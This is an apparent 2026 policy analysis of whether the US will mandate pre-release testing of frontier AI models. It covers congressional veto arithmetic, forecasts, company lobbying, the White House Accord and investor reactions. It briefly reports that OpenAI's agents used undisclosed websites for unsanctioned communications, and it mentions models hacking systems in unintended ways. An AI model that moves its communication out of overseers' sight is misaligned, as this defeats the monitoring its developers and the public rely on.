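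Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models. After it won, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, repeated the promise in vaguer terms. Labour had enough seats to pass a bill without opposition votes, yet more than two years later Britain has no such law. Even a government with the votes to pass a bill can postpone it with few consequences for ministers.

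These three cases don't show how often such steps lead to lasting rules, because all three are failures, and plenty of laws also began as promises and drafts. But the cases suggest checking whether someone who hasn't committed to a rule can still stop it, and whether the next leader could cancel it alone.

### The votes in the new Congress

In Washington, a binding law depends mainly on Trump. Overriding his veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The new House will have 260 Democrats and 173 Republicans (CBS News, *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*), with two Louisiana seats going to runoffs on December 12 (Los Angeles Times, *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount*, 2026). The Senate will divide 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November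 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats | 260 | 56 |
| Votes needed to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republican votes needed if every Democrat agrees | 30 | 11 |
| Share of Republicans | 17% | 25% |

Winning both runoffs would reduce the House gap to 28. The Senate is harder because a quarter of its Republicans would have to vote against their own president. Even a bill that Trump was willing to sign would normally need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes.

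Majorities that large are possible on related subjects. On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from the electricity costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. Some Republicans also want to work on AI safety itself. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, for example, co-chairs a new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members.

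The FRONTIER Act could become weaker evidence that a law is coming, because it may lose the support of its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Lori Trahan may advance her revised version without him and that he has not yet agreed to her changes. The revision would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, and it would override fewer state laws. Advocates of regulation will probably prefer it to the earlier version.

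Preemption was already by far the most controversial part of the June draft, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Narrowing it can win over states and safety groups, but also removes the main thing companies and many Republicans wanted from a federal law.

Even without Republican votes, Democrats will control committee agendas and can compel executives to testify. In October, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools had acted in unintended ways. Hearings could uncover evidence that changes Republicans' minds, but a chair can also hold them only for publicity.

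Democrats haven't settled which committee would lead. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their own authority.

### Could Trump make a deal?

Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. He has hinted at some flexibility on Democratic legislation in general. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports that just before the election he told a podcast he would "become Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, but then said that "at some point we'll probably make deals".

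A veto threat also doesn't commit a president to a veto. A president who would accept a mild testing law has good reason to threaten to veto any testing law, because Democrats may then offer him a milder one. But Trump has also acted on his opposition, by rescinding Biden's order and weakening his own, which suggests that his threat is more than a bargaining tactic.

Public opinion gives him some reason to compromise. AP reports that 64% of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing "too fast". Most voters in an October Reuters poll wanted new regulation. In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

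Voters' support for testing before release is less clear. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, and on the same day voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Senator Chuck Schumer, who will probably lead the Senate, has named data centres' energy costs as a priority. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats look for common ground with the White House's March framework for legislation. AP describes that framework as covering children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. Congress could therefore pass a popular AI law that requires no model testing.

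A testing duty might become law as part of a bill that Congress must pass each year, either one of the 12 appropriations bills that fund the government or the defence bill. Trump could veto a stand-alone AI bill with few consequences, but vetoing one of these could close agencies or delay military programmes. Democrats would also have to decide whether a testing duty was worth a government shutdown. A provision in a spending bill usually expires with the funding, so a permanent duty would fit better in the defence bill.

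Members of both parties are already trying to attach limits on AI chip exports to this year's defence bill, and both Jeffries and the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, have supported the idea. If Trump signs a bill with those limits, that will be evidence that he can tolerate an AI restriction in a package he needs. It would be weaker evidence that he would tolerate a testing requirement, because fear of China and a spy scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive have given the chip limits unusual support.

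Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate". He thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. Nat Purser, whose organisation campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP that she sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress and is more hopeful than she was a year ago. Neither report includes a numerical estimate, and Mills was talking about AI legislation in general.

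The chance of a law may well be rising, but a stand-alone law passed over Trump's objection still looks unlikely without a serious incident that changes many Republicans' minds at once. A negotiated bill is more plausible, and the experience of California and New York suggests it would be milder than the one Democrats introduce.

A state could act sooner, because Trump can't veto its laws. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. But a state would struggle to staff the reviews and might face a federal challenge in court.

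### What forecasters estimated before the elections

Forecasting sites have asked several related questions, but few are specifically about compulsory outside testing.

Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which covered laws and orders adopted during 2026, stood at 21% on July 26, 2026, with 820 forecasters. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, a play-money version of the same question, stood at 26% on May 9. Either would resolve as yes if the government imposed one new safety requirement, such as incident reporting, on a private AI developer or deployer, so a law that didn't require outside testing could count.

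Polymarket's real-money market *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* covered only bills signed into law by the end of 2026, including bans on releasing particular AI systems and limits on training. Its price implied a 28% chance on May 14. By June 3, after Trump had cancelled one order and signed a voluntary one, the price was 9%, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*. A fall makes sense, but total trading was only about $98,000 in May and $99,000 in June, so a handful of traders could have caused it.

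The longer-range forecasts are older. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029. That August, they gave a 10% chance that the US government would have formal veto power over frontier AI deployment before 2028 (Metaculus, *Will the United States government have formal veto power*, 2025).

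The Metaculus question *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman, 2025) stood at 60% in October 2025. Every developer might get third-party evaluations voluntarily, so the remaining 40% isn't an estimate of the chance of a law.

These estimates came before Mythos, the attack on Hugging Face and the midterms, so the 25% figure is probably too low now. Raising it to 50% would require new evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 3.

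Forecasting sites are also sometimes wrong. Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025) asked whether reporting requirements like Biden's would remain in place at the end of 2025. The forecast probability was 15% that November, more than nine months after Trump rescinded Biden's order, and 5% on a duplicate question on the site.

### Steps to watch, from strongest to weakest

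1. Officials fine a developer or block a launch under a testing law. This would show that the rule binds in practice.
2. A president signs a statute that names an evaluator and a start date. Developers would then have a legal duty, although officials might need years to define its terms.
3. Trump commits to signing a specific text, or leaders of both parties put a testing duty into the final version of a must-pass bill. Either would mean that the largest obstacle had probably gone.
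4. The House passes a bill with at least 290 votes, or the Senate with at least 67. Trump's veto might then fail, if the other chamber could match the result.
5. A committee approves a bill with several Republican votes. Its sponsors would have begun to build the coalition they need.
6. Congress gives CAISI or the NSA enough money to test every frontier release. More testing would follow, but it might stay voluntary.
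7. Members introduce bills in January. They have to do this anyway, because the old bills lapse, so the number of Republican co-sponsors matters more than the number of bills.
8. Politicians give speeches, hold hearings or leak drafts. These reveal which ideas are under discussion, but very little about whether any of them will become law.

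## How do AI companies respond to the prospect of a rule?

In 2026, the leading AI companies mostly responded by negotiating the terms of a future rule and making voluntary promises. OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress for binding legislation, and six companies signed a nonbinding accord with President Trump. There is little evidence that any developer released a model early or moved a launch abroad to avoid a rule. Some companies also tightened their testing, but they would probably have done much of that anyway because their models had just broken into real systems.

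### Telling a response from ordinary conduct

A company is responding to a possible rule only if it would have acted differently without one. Nobody can directly observe what it would have done, but some kinds of evidence would help.

| Response | Why a company might choose it | What would set it apart from ordinary conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Build compliance early | It avoids a delay later, when testers may be scarce | Work that matches a bill's requirements and has little other use |
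| Lobby over the terms | A few words can decide whether a launch has to wait | Requests that help the company but add nothing to safety |
| Adopt voluntary measures | Legislators may decide that a law is unnecessary | Promises that grow when a bill advances and fade when it fails |
| Release before the rule takes effect | The model escapes the first reviews | A launch moved forward from its planned date, with tests cut short |
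| Move or restrict launches | The model stays outside the rule's scope | Launches that differ between places or customers only where the rules differ |

### Building compliance early

OpenAI has described the most extensive preparations. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, lists stronger isolation for research systems and wider monitoring of models during training and tests. OpenAI also required GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, to pass an alignment evaluation (a check on whether a model does what its developers intend) before more staff could use it. The company is developing a framework for reporting serious misbehaviour by its models. Lehane hopes the framework will inform federal policy, and OpenAI would have to change very little if Congress copied it.

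The attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI enough reason to take all these steps, regardless of what it expected from Congress. Existing rules could also explain some of them. OpenAI (2026) says it was the first US company to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which already requires risk assessments and outside evaluators.

Comparing companies just above and just below a threshold would be more informative. If those above the FRONTIER Act's threshold for licensed verifiers started hiring them and those below didn't, the bill would be the most likely explanation. But there are so few frontier developers that the comparison might rest on two or three firms.

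### What OpenAI has asked for

OpenAI's public position has changed with the political climate. In 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. By March 2025, with Trump back in office, Axios (2025) found that the top companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to asking for the policies they needed to grow and beat China.

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on June 2, 2026, the day Trump signed his executive order. Altman met congressional leaders that week, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. In a policy agenda released on June 3, OpenAI said Congress should require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models, and federal law should override state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists. The agenda did not say a developer would have to wait for CAISI's results.

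On September 9, Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned in December. He wanted the regulation to include common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting, and to apply only to the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems.

Press coverage made OpenAI's request to Congress sound stricter than it was. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists among the demands that models pass alignment evaluations before deployment. In Lehane's own text, the evaluation requirement is one OpenAI set up for Astra, and it applies to internal use. He wants governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but he doesn't propose a waiting period before release or say who could block a release. Congress could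 grant most of his requests and still let OpenAI decide when to release each model.

The call also required little of OpenAI. Lehane endorsed four California bills, some of which the company had previously declined to support, but all four had already passed the legislature, and the governor signed two of them that day. He named no federal bill. Endorsing one that would create a power to block releases, such as the SAFE AI Act, would have been a much bigger commitment.

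OpenAI also had a reputation to repair when it called for mandatory national rules. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* carries a Reuters report that the company's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned communications. The call could still be sincere, since the same incidents could have changed executives' minds. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI had also pushed California to toughen SB 53, which it originally opposed.

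### Anthropic writes its own bill

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI by asking for the government to have the power to block releases. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presented the proposal in June as part of its Advanced AI Framework. According to The Decoder, Dario Amodei compared it to aviation, where aircraft must pass a technical inspection first.

The June framework would let governments block or deter deployments that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Civil penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

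The draft bill that Anthropic confirmed on October 16 looks narrower, because the government could act only against an imminent danger and would need a judge's order. If evaluators believed a model had a 10% chance of enabling a billion-dollar cyberattack within two years, most people would call that risk significant, but a judge could reasonably find that it wasn't imminent. Anthropic's spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

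The draft would also stop every other federal agency from suspending a model. The June export order forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, so the company would benefit directly from this clause. The public might benefit too, since officials could no longer use an unrelated law to punish a company they disliked. The FRONTIER Act contains a similar limit, which suggests the idea appeals to more than one company.

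Anthropic's position on state law is harder to judge. In June it wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Its proposed bill would override some state laws, which is consistent with that statement only if the bill is strong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

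Anthropic has also backed its campaign with money, announcing a donation to Public First Action, a political group, in a post that promotes its framework. It calls the framework the strongest proposal from any frontier laboratory or policymaker. Anthropic is lobbying for stricter rules than the US has now, on terms it wrote itself.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

These four companies have been less specific about binding American rules. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry watchdog like FINRA. Google signed the EU's AI Code of Practice in 2025 while warning that it and the AI Act could slow AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called other parts harmful to innovation.

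Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said "We welcome this effort by the Administration" when Trump signed the June executive order, according to Gold. Microsoft has also agreed to let CAISI test its models. A company's support for a voluntary scheme is weak evidence of how it would react to a compulsory one.

California's SB 1047 was a better test of companies' views, because it would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill in 2024, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

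### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) Microsoft was not among the signatories. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four commitments, under which each company would:

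1. monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they don't hack systems in unintended ways;
2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and fixing any problems;
3. work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

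The companies also agreed to meet to develop common standards. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology.

Trump called the AI Responsibility Accord "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026), but it contains no penalties, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. A company that advertised an audit it never commissioned might face a claim for deceiving customers, but only under existing consumer law.

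The signatories disagreed about what should come next. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks, by then advising Trump again, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Both readings fit the Accord's text, which states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The Accord is closer to an audit requirement than to a pre-release evaluation. An outside auditor would check whether the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, was monitoring it properly, but the developer could release Heron before the auditor arrived.

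The companies also have a lot of freedom in choosing auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified or what independence requires. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then give them a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so stricter qualifications would help her business, but her objection is still a good one. Anthropic has already hired Accenture, with which it has a joint business, and the Accord offers no way to decide whether Accenture counts as independent.

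#### What has happened since

The White House announced its first deadlines on December 3, after officials met the signatories. According to CNA, each company agreed that by December 31 it would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date.

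A company can meet the December deadline for auditors by signing a contract, even if the auditor hasn't examined anything. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with outside evaluators by mid-November, so the deadline may change little for them. Meta, Nvidia and xAI will be a better test of whether the Accord affects how companies behave.

A federal task force that Trump announced on October 4 is also due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring says the task force has 120 days, which would make the report due around February 1. If the report recommends legislation, the Accord will seem more likely to become the basis for a law than to take the place of one.

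### Does self-regulation prevent laws?

Companies sometimes regulate themselves to prevent legislation. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modeled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, people who want a law have to spend time and money campaigning for it. Companies can prevent the campaign by regulating themselves just enough that it is no longer worth the time and money.

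Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and a campaign for it would cost the public 30. The public would gain 70 by campaigning, so companies can prevent the campaign and avoid the stricter law by offering voluntary measures worth slightly more than 70. If the campaign would cost only 10, companies would have to offer measures worth more than 90.

The model therefore predicts that companies will do more voluntarily when they face a stronger threat of regulation. The three economists tested this with data on toxic chemical releases in each US state. They measured the threat by membership of conservation groups, assuming that large groups can campaign more cheaply. Releases fell faster in states where more people belonged to such groups.

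This is evidence that the threat of a rule can change what companies do, but it isn't proof, because states with many conservationists may differ in other ways, such as having more customers who avoid polluting firms.

The timing of the Accord fits the theory fairly well. Companies signed it after a summer of alarming incidents, and they accepted firm dates a month after an election that made legislation more likely. But OpenAI and Anthropic were also asking Congress for a law, which suggests they weren't only trying to prevent one. They may have wanted a mild law soon instead of a stricter one later.

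It is also much harder to check whether companies are keeping to the Accord than whether factories are polluting less. The economists could compare quantities of chemicals, but outsiders have no common measure of how well a company monitors its models. A company could therefore get most of the political benefit from the Accord with much less effort than cutting pollution takes.

So far the Accord hasn't stopped legislators from proposing laws. Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act six weeks after the signing. The theory can be tested better in 2027. It predicts that the signatories will strengthen their promises if a bill gains Republican votes and lose interest in them if Trump's veto looks certain to hold.

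### What would a delay cost?

Companies care about the length of a review because leading models don't keep their lead for long. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general capability, and models have held first place on it for a median of about seven weeks.

Suppose Heron would lead for exactly that long before a rival released something better. The table shows what would happen if officials delayed only Heron, and what would happen if they delayed every developer's models equally.

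| Length of hold | Share of a 49-day lead | Heron's lead if only Heron waits | Heron's lead if everyone waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 29% | 35 days | 49 days |
| 30 days | 61% | 19 days | 49 days |
| 90 days | 184% | None: the rival launches 41 days earlier | 49 days |

With an equal 30-day hold, Heron launches on day 30 and its rival on day 79, so Heron keeps its 49-day lead. Customers get both models a month later, and both companies wait longer for their revenue. This helps explain why companies argued over whether the government should get 14 or 90 days, and why a company might accept a hold that its rivals share.

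Anthropic seems to reason this way about slowing down in general. Mowshowitz reads its draft prospectus as a promise to accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but to slow development only if the whole industry does.

A rule that applies to every company can still delay some models longer than others. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA could clear a rival's model in 30 days but extend Heron's review to 60. Heron's developer would then lose 30 days relative to its rival, or 61% of a typical lead. Companies therefore have good reason to want predictable reviews as well as short ones. The model in first place when the rule began would also get a one-time benefit, because it would keep its lead for 30 extra days.

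These percentages probably overstate the financial loss, because a model keeps earning money after it loses first place and not all customers switch to the latest leader. A review can also overlap with work the developer would do anyway. If Heron's developer needed 20 more days to finish its safeguards, a 30-day review would delay the launch by 10 days, or about 20% of a typical lead.

### Launching early or somewhere else

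A rule's start date can give developers a strong reason to hurry. Suppose a 30-day review becomes compulsory on January 1 and a developer's new model will be ready on January 10. If the developer completes its testing and then the review, it can launch on February 9. If it cuts ten days of testing, it can launch on December 31, 40 days earlier. Legislators could remove most of this incentive by also requiring a review of models released shortly before the start date.

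No public evidence shows that a developer released a model early in 2026 to beat a rule. Frequent releases are weak evidence of this, because competition already gives companies a reason to release models often. The nearest deadline is January 1, 2027, when New York's RAISE Act takes effect, but that law requires documents much like those California requires, so releasing a model before then would save very little.

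A case from Europe suggests that developers don't always rush to release models before a rule takes effect. Under the EU's AI Act, general-purpose models on the market before August 2, 2025 got two extra years to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, five days too late to qualify. The model may not have been ready sooner, but OpenAI evidently didn't think the extra time was worth an earlier launch.

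Restricted launches were common in 2026, but companies gave reasons for them other than a possible rule. Anthropic limited access to Mythos because of its hacking ability, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A rule that covered only public releases would give developers another reason to sell their strongest models privately, though the FRONTIER Act would also cover privately sold models.

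In 2024, Meta withheld a new model from the EU but planned to offer it elsewhere. It blamed unpredictable regulation in the EU. A similar case in the United States would be stronger evidence than a general warning that rules drive innovation overseas.

### Would rules protect the biggest companies?

Critics close to the White House argue that OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that will protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. The concern is reasonable, because legal work, security and audits have large fixed costs. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes up 0.1% of a $20 billion annual budget but 2% of a $1 billion one.

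The main proposals exempt most small companies. A startup with $20 million in AI revenue and $100 million in research spending would have no duties under Anthropic's framework, whose thresholds are $500 million and $1 billion, respectively. The FRONTIER Act would require the same startup to publish reports if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but not to hire an auditor or verifier.

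The objection is stronger for companies approaching a threshold. Under Anthropic's framework, a challenger with almost no revenue would have the same duties as OpenAI as soon as its research spending reached $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because it adds duties in stages.

It is also stronger where a proposal has no size threshold. The American AI Security Act would let the Commerce Department define which models are covered, and its definition could include those of small developers. OpenAI's "capability-based" approach leaves the same ambiguity. Lehane would exempt startups "operating nowhere near the frontier" but doesn't say what should happen to a startup that reaches it.

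Companies could also gain from a law that doesn't burden small rivals, such as a mild federal law that replaced stricter state laws, which would help every large developer. The evidence supports this concern better than the fear that startups would have to pay for audits, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for federal law to override some state rules.

### Would foreign and open-weight developers gain?

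A US rule could delay American models while people download similar ones from abroad. The size of this risk depends partly on how far behind the foreign models are. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. The gap may have changed, and it may be wider in practice than in test scores, because developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks.

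If American developers' released models are three months ahead, a 30-day hold would use up about a third of that lead, a 60-day hold about two-thirds, and a 90-day hold all of it. The developers would still have better models in their laboratories, because a review before release doesn't stop them from training the next one. Many customers would also have legal or security reasons not to switch to a foreign model for a month. A short hold therefore looks tolerable on these figures, but a 90-day hold would be much harder to defend.

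Officials could make a foreign company follow the same rule if it sells access to its model in the United States. They couldn't do much about a developer in another country that publishes its model's weights and has no American business.

The gap also limits what a rule can achieve for safety. If open models match a dangerous ability three months later, a review can only delay criminals' access to it. That delay can give companies time to repair their software, a period Lehane calls the "defenders window". He also argues that open models can help defenders and that most such models compete on cost and control, so he doesn't want safety law to become "open-weights policy by another name".

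Size thresholds make it harder for a rule to cover foreign developers. A Chinese laboratory that spent $600 million a year on research and gave its model away would fall below both of Anthropic's financial thresholds. Legislators could cover it by basing the rule only on a model's capability, but that rule would also cover an American startup of the same size with an equally capable model.

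## How do investors read the prospect of a rule?

Nobody has measured how much the prospect of compulsory testing before release affects the value of AI companies. The effect is probably too small to see on an ordinary trading day, and when AI shares moved sharply in 2026, investors had other reasons to trade. On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq fell 5.5%. The pattern of losses fits fears about data centres better than fears of AI regulation, which some reports blamed.

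### From news to a share price

A share price depends on what investors expect the company to earn, so news about a rule matters only if it changes those expectations. As a first approximation:

expected price move = change in the rule's probability × the rule's effect on the company's value

Suppose a testing rule would cost a developer 4% of its value. A House committee approves the bill, and investors raise the chance that it becomes law from 20% to 33%, as the analyst did in the earlier committee-vote example. The developer's share price should fall by 0.13 × 4%, or about 0.5%. If the bill later becomes law, the chance rises by the remaining 67 percentage points, and the price should fall by about another 2.7%. If investors were already sure the bill would become law, the signing should have no effect on the price.

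A loss of 4% is probably too high for a short review that delays everyone equally. If a rule postponed all of a company's profits by one month, and investors wanted a return of 10% a year, the company would lose about 0.8% of its value. The delay would have to last about five months to cost 4%. A shorter review could cost as much if rivals didn't have to wait, or if officials might block a profitable model entirely.

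A large technology share often moves by 1% or 2% in a day for reasons that have nothing to do with AI policy. Economists therefore calculate an abnormal return, which is the part of a share's price change that general market movement does not explain:

*AR* = *R* − (α + β*R*ₘ)

Here *R* is the share's return that day, *R*ₘ is the market's return, α is the share's usual daily drift, and β measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market. Researchers estimate α and β from several months of earlier trading. If a share has a β of 1.5 and no drift, it should fall 3% when the market falls 2%. If it falls 3.5% instead, its abnormal return is −0.5%.

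An event study applies this calculation to the days when particular news came out, but abnormal returns are noisy too. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by about 1.5 percentage points from day to day, a fall of 0.5% is unremarkable. A researcher would need more than 30 separate events of that size for their average to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and there have not been that many comparable surprises from Washington about AI testing.

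The right shares to study were also hard to find. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed when most of this year's policy news broke, so stock market investors could buy into Anthropic only through companies such as Amazon and Google, which own stakes in it. Suppose a stake in Anthropic makes up 5% of such a company's value. A rule that cut Anthropic's value by 4% would cut the shareholding company's value by 0.2%, and a 13-point rise in the rule's probability would lower that company's share price by less than 0.03%.

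### The sell-off of November 5

Investors initially seemed to welcome the election result. On November 4 the S&P 500 rose 1.6% and the Dow Jones index rose 3%, its best performance after a midterm in 44 years (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). Oil prices fell more than 8%, which helped, as did hopes that a divided government would mean steadier policy.

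The next day, the Nasdaq Composite had its worst session since April 2025. The closing figures in the table come from *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The last column subtracts the Nasdaq's move from each share's move, which gives a rough abnormal return if the share normally moves one for one with the Nasdaq.

| Share or index | Business | Move on November 5 | Compared with the Nasdaq Composite |
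|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Chips | −17% | −11.5 points |
| Nebius | Rents out AI computing | −15% | −9.5 points |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | Chips | −12% | −6.5 points |
| CoreWeave | Rents out AI computing | −10% | −4.5 points |
| Nvidia | Chips | −9% | −3.5 points |
| GE Vernova | Power equipment | −7.4% | −1.9 points |
| Microsoft | Software, cloud and AI | −3.6% | +1.9 points |
| Amazon | Retail, cloud and AI | −2.2% | +3.3 points |
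| Alphabet | Search, cloud and AI | −2.2% | +3.3 points |

A proper study would estimate α and β for each share. Chip shares usually swing more than the index, so part of their extra loss is normal. The Nasdaq also contains many AI companies, so comparing a share with it hides any loss that hit the whole industry.

#### Was it about testing rules?

Nvidia's stock fell four times as far as Alphabet's, which is odd if investors mostly feared a rule on releases. Alphabet owns Google, which would have to submit its frontier models for testing, while Nvidia makes chips and would be affected mainly if developers bought fewer of them.

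A reasonable objection to this argument is that Nvidia depends heavily on AI, while Alphabet earns most of its money from other things, such as search advertising. If AI accounted for 20% of Alphabet's value and 90% of Nvidia's, any news that cut the value of AI business by 10% would take 2% off Alphabet and 9% off Nvidia, which is close to what happened. The closing prices on November 5 therefore can't settle the matter by themselves.

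The relative size of the falls in share prices is more informative. On November 4, while the wider market was rising, the electricity producer Vistra fell 14% and Vertiv, which supplies power and cooling equipment to data centres, fell 13%. Nvidia lost only 3%, and some of the biggest technology companies rose. This pattern fits a slowdown in data-centre construction better than a rule on model releases, which would be unlikely to hurt an electricity producer before it hurt the developers. A slowdown might even please shareholders who thought the big technology companies were spending too much on construction.

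Investors also had definite news about construction. Voters had just approved limits on data centres, and Democrats had won many governorships. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity due to be added in the United States in 2028. Michael O'Rourke of the brokerage JonesTrading called the slowdown "the real key theme" of the election.

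The idea that AI regulation caused the fall comes partly from loose wording. The Indian Express carried a Reuters report, written while markets were open, that blamed "fears of tighter AI regulation". But the analyst it quoted on the subject, Melissa Brown of SimCorp, talked about politicians who wanted to slow AI infrastructure. A day later, Claims Journal reported concerns that the new Congress would slow AI development and doubts that AI spending would pay off. Construction limits and model tests could both count as "regulation", but they would affect different companies.

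Other problems were already hurting these shares. CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value since the Nasdaq's record on October 6, as higher interest rates made it harder for them to borrow. On November 5, the cost of insuring $100 of CoreWeave's debt for five years reached a record of about $12.70 a year. Two Federal Reserve officials hinted at further rate rises that day. Qualcomm and Arm, two chip designers, each fell about 11% after disappointing results.

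SpaceX is harder to interpret. It owns xAI, a frontier developer, and its shares fell more than 10% during the day, which could reflect investors' fear of testing rules. But shares in Tesla, Elon Musk's car company, also fell more than 10%, and Tesla doesn't release frontier models. Musk had spent nearly half a billion dollars backing Republican candidates, so investors may instead have thought that both companies had lost political influence.

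By this formula, if the elections had raised the chance of a testing law by 13 percentage points, the law would have to cut the value of the entire Nasdaq by 42% to explain a 5.5% fall. A more plausible loss of 4% would explain about half a percentage point, less than a tenth of the fall. Even that estimate assumes the law would hurt every company on the Nasdaq as much as it hurt an AI developer.

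### Cleaner dates

Days with a single, unexpected piece of news about AI policy would make better tests. Five dates in 2026 look promising, but each has a problem.

| Date | News | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| May 4 | The New York Times reports that the White House may vet new models | Investors could not tell what the terms would be |
| May 21 | Trump calls off the signing of his executive order | The draft order was voluntary |
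| June 2 | Trump signs a milder version | The leaked draft had already revealed most of the contents |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models | This was a suspension of released models and not a testing rule |
| September 14 | Markets open for the first time since Dario Amodei urged the industry to slow down | He wanted companies to cooperate as well as governments to act |

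No published event study appears to isolate the effect of news about pre-release testing. May 21 might be the best date to start with, since Trump changed his mind at the last minute. But even the direction of the effect is unclear, because investors who disliked the review would have bought developers' shares, while those who feared a stricter order later might have sold them.

Share prices in the weeks around these announcements aren't much help either. Polymarket's implied chance of an AI safety law by the end of 2026 fell by 19 points between May 14 and June 3. If such a law would reduce developers' value by 4%, the lower odds should have raised their value by about 0.8% over those 13 trading days. With daily noise of 1.5 percentage points, their shares could easily have moved by 5% in either direction in that time for other reasons.

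#### The reaction to the June order

Anthropic was not yet listed on a stock exchange at the time of the June export order, but traders were betting on its value through a contract on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. Malwa reported in *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown* that the contract fell 3.7%, to about $1,627. According to Oninvest, it then recovered to about $1,711 amid news on June 17 that an Anthropic executive expected the restrictions to end within days. That was roughly 1% above its price just before the order.

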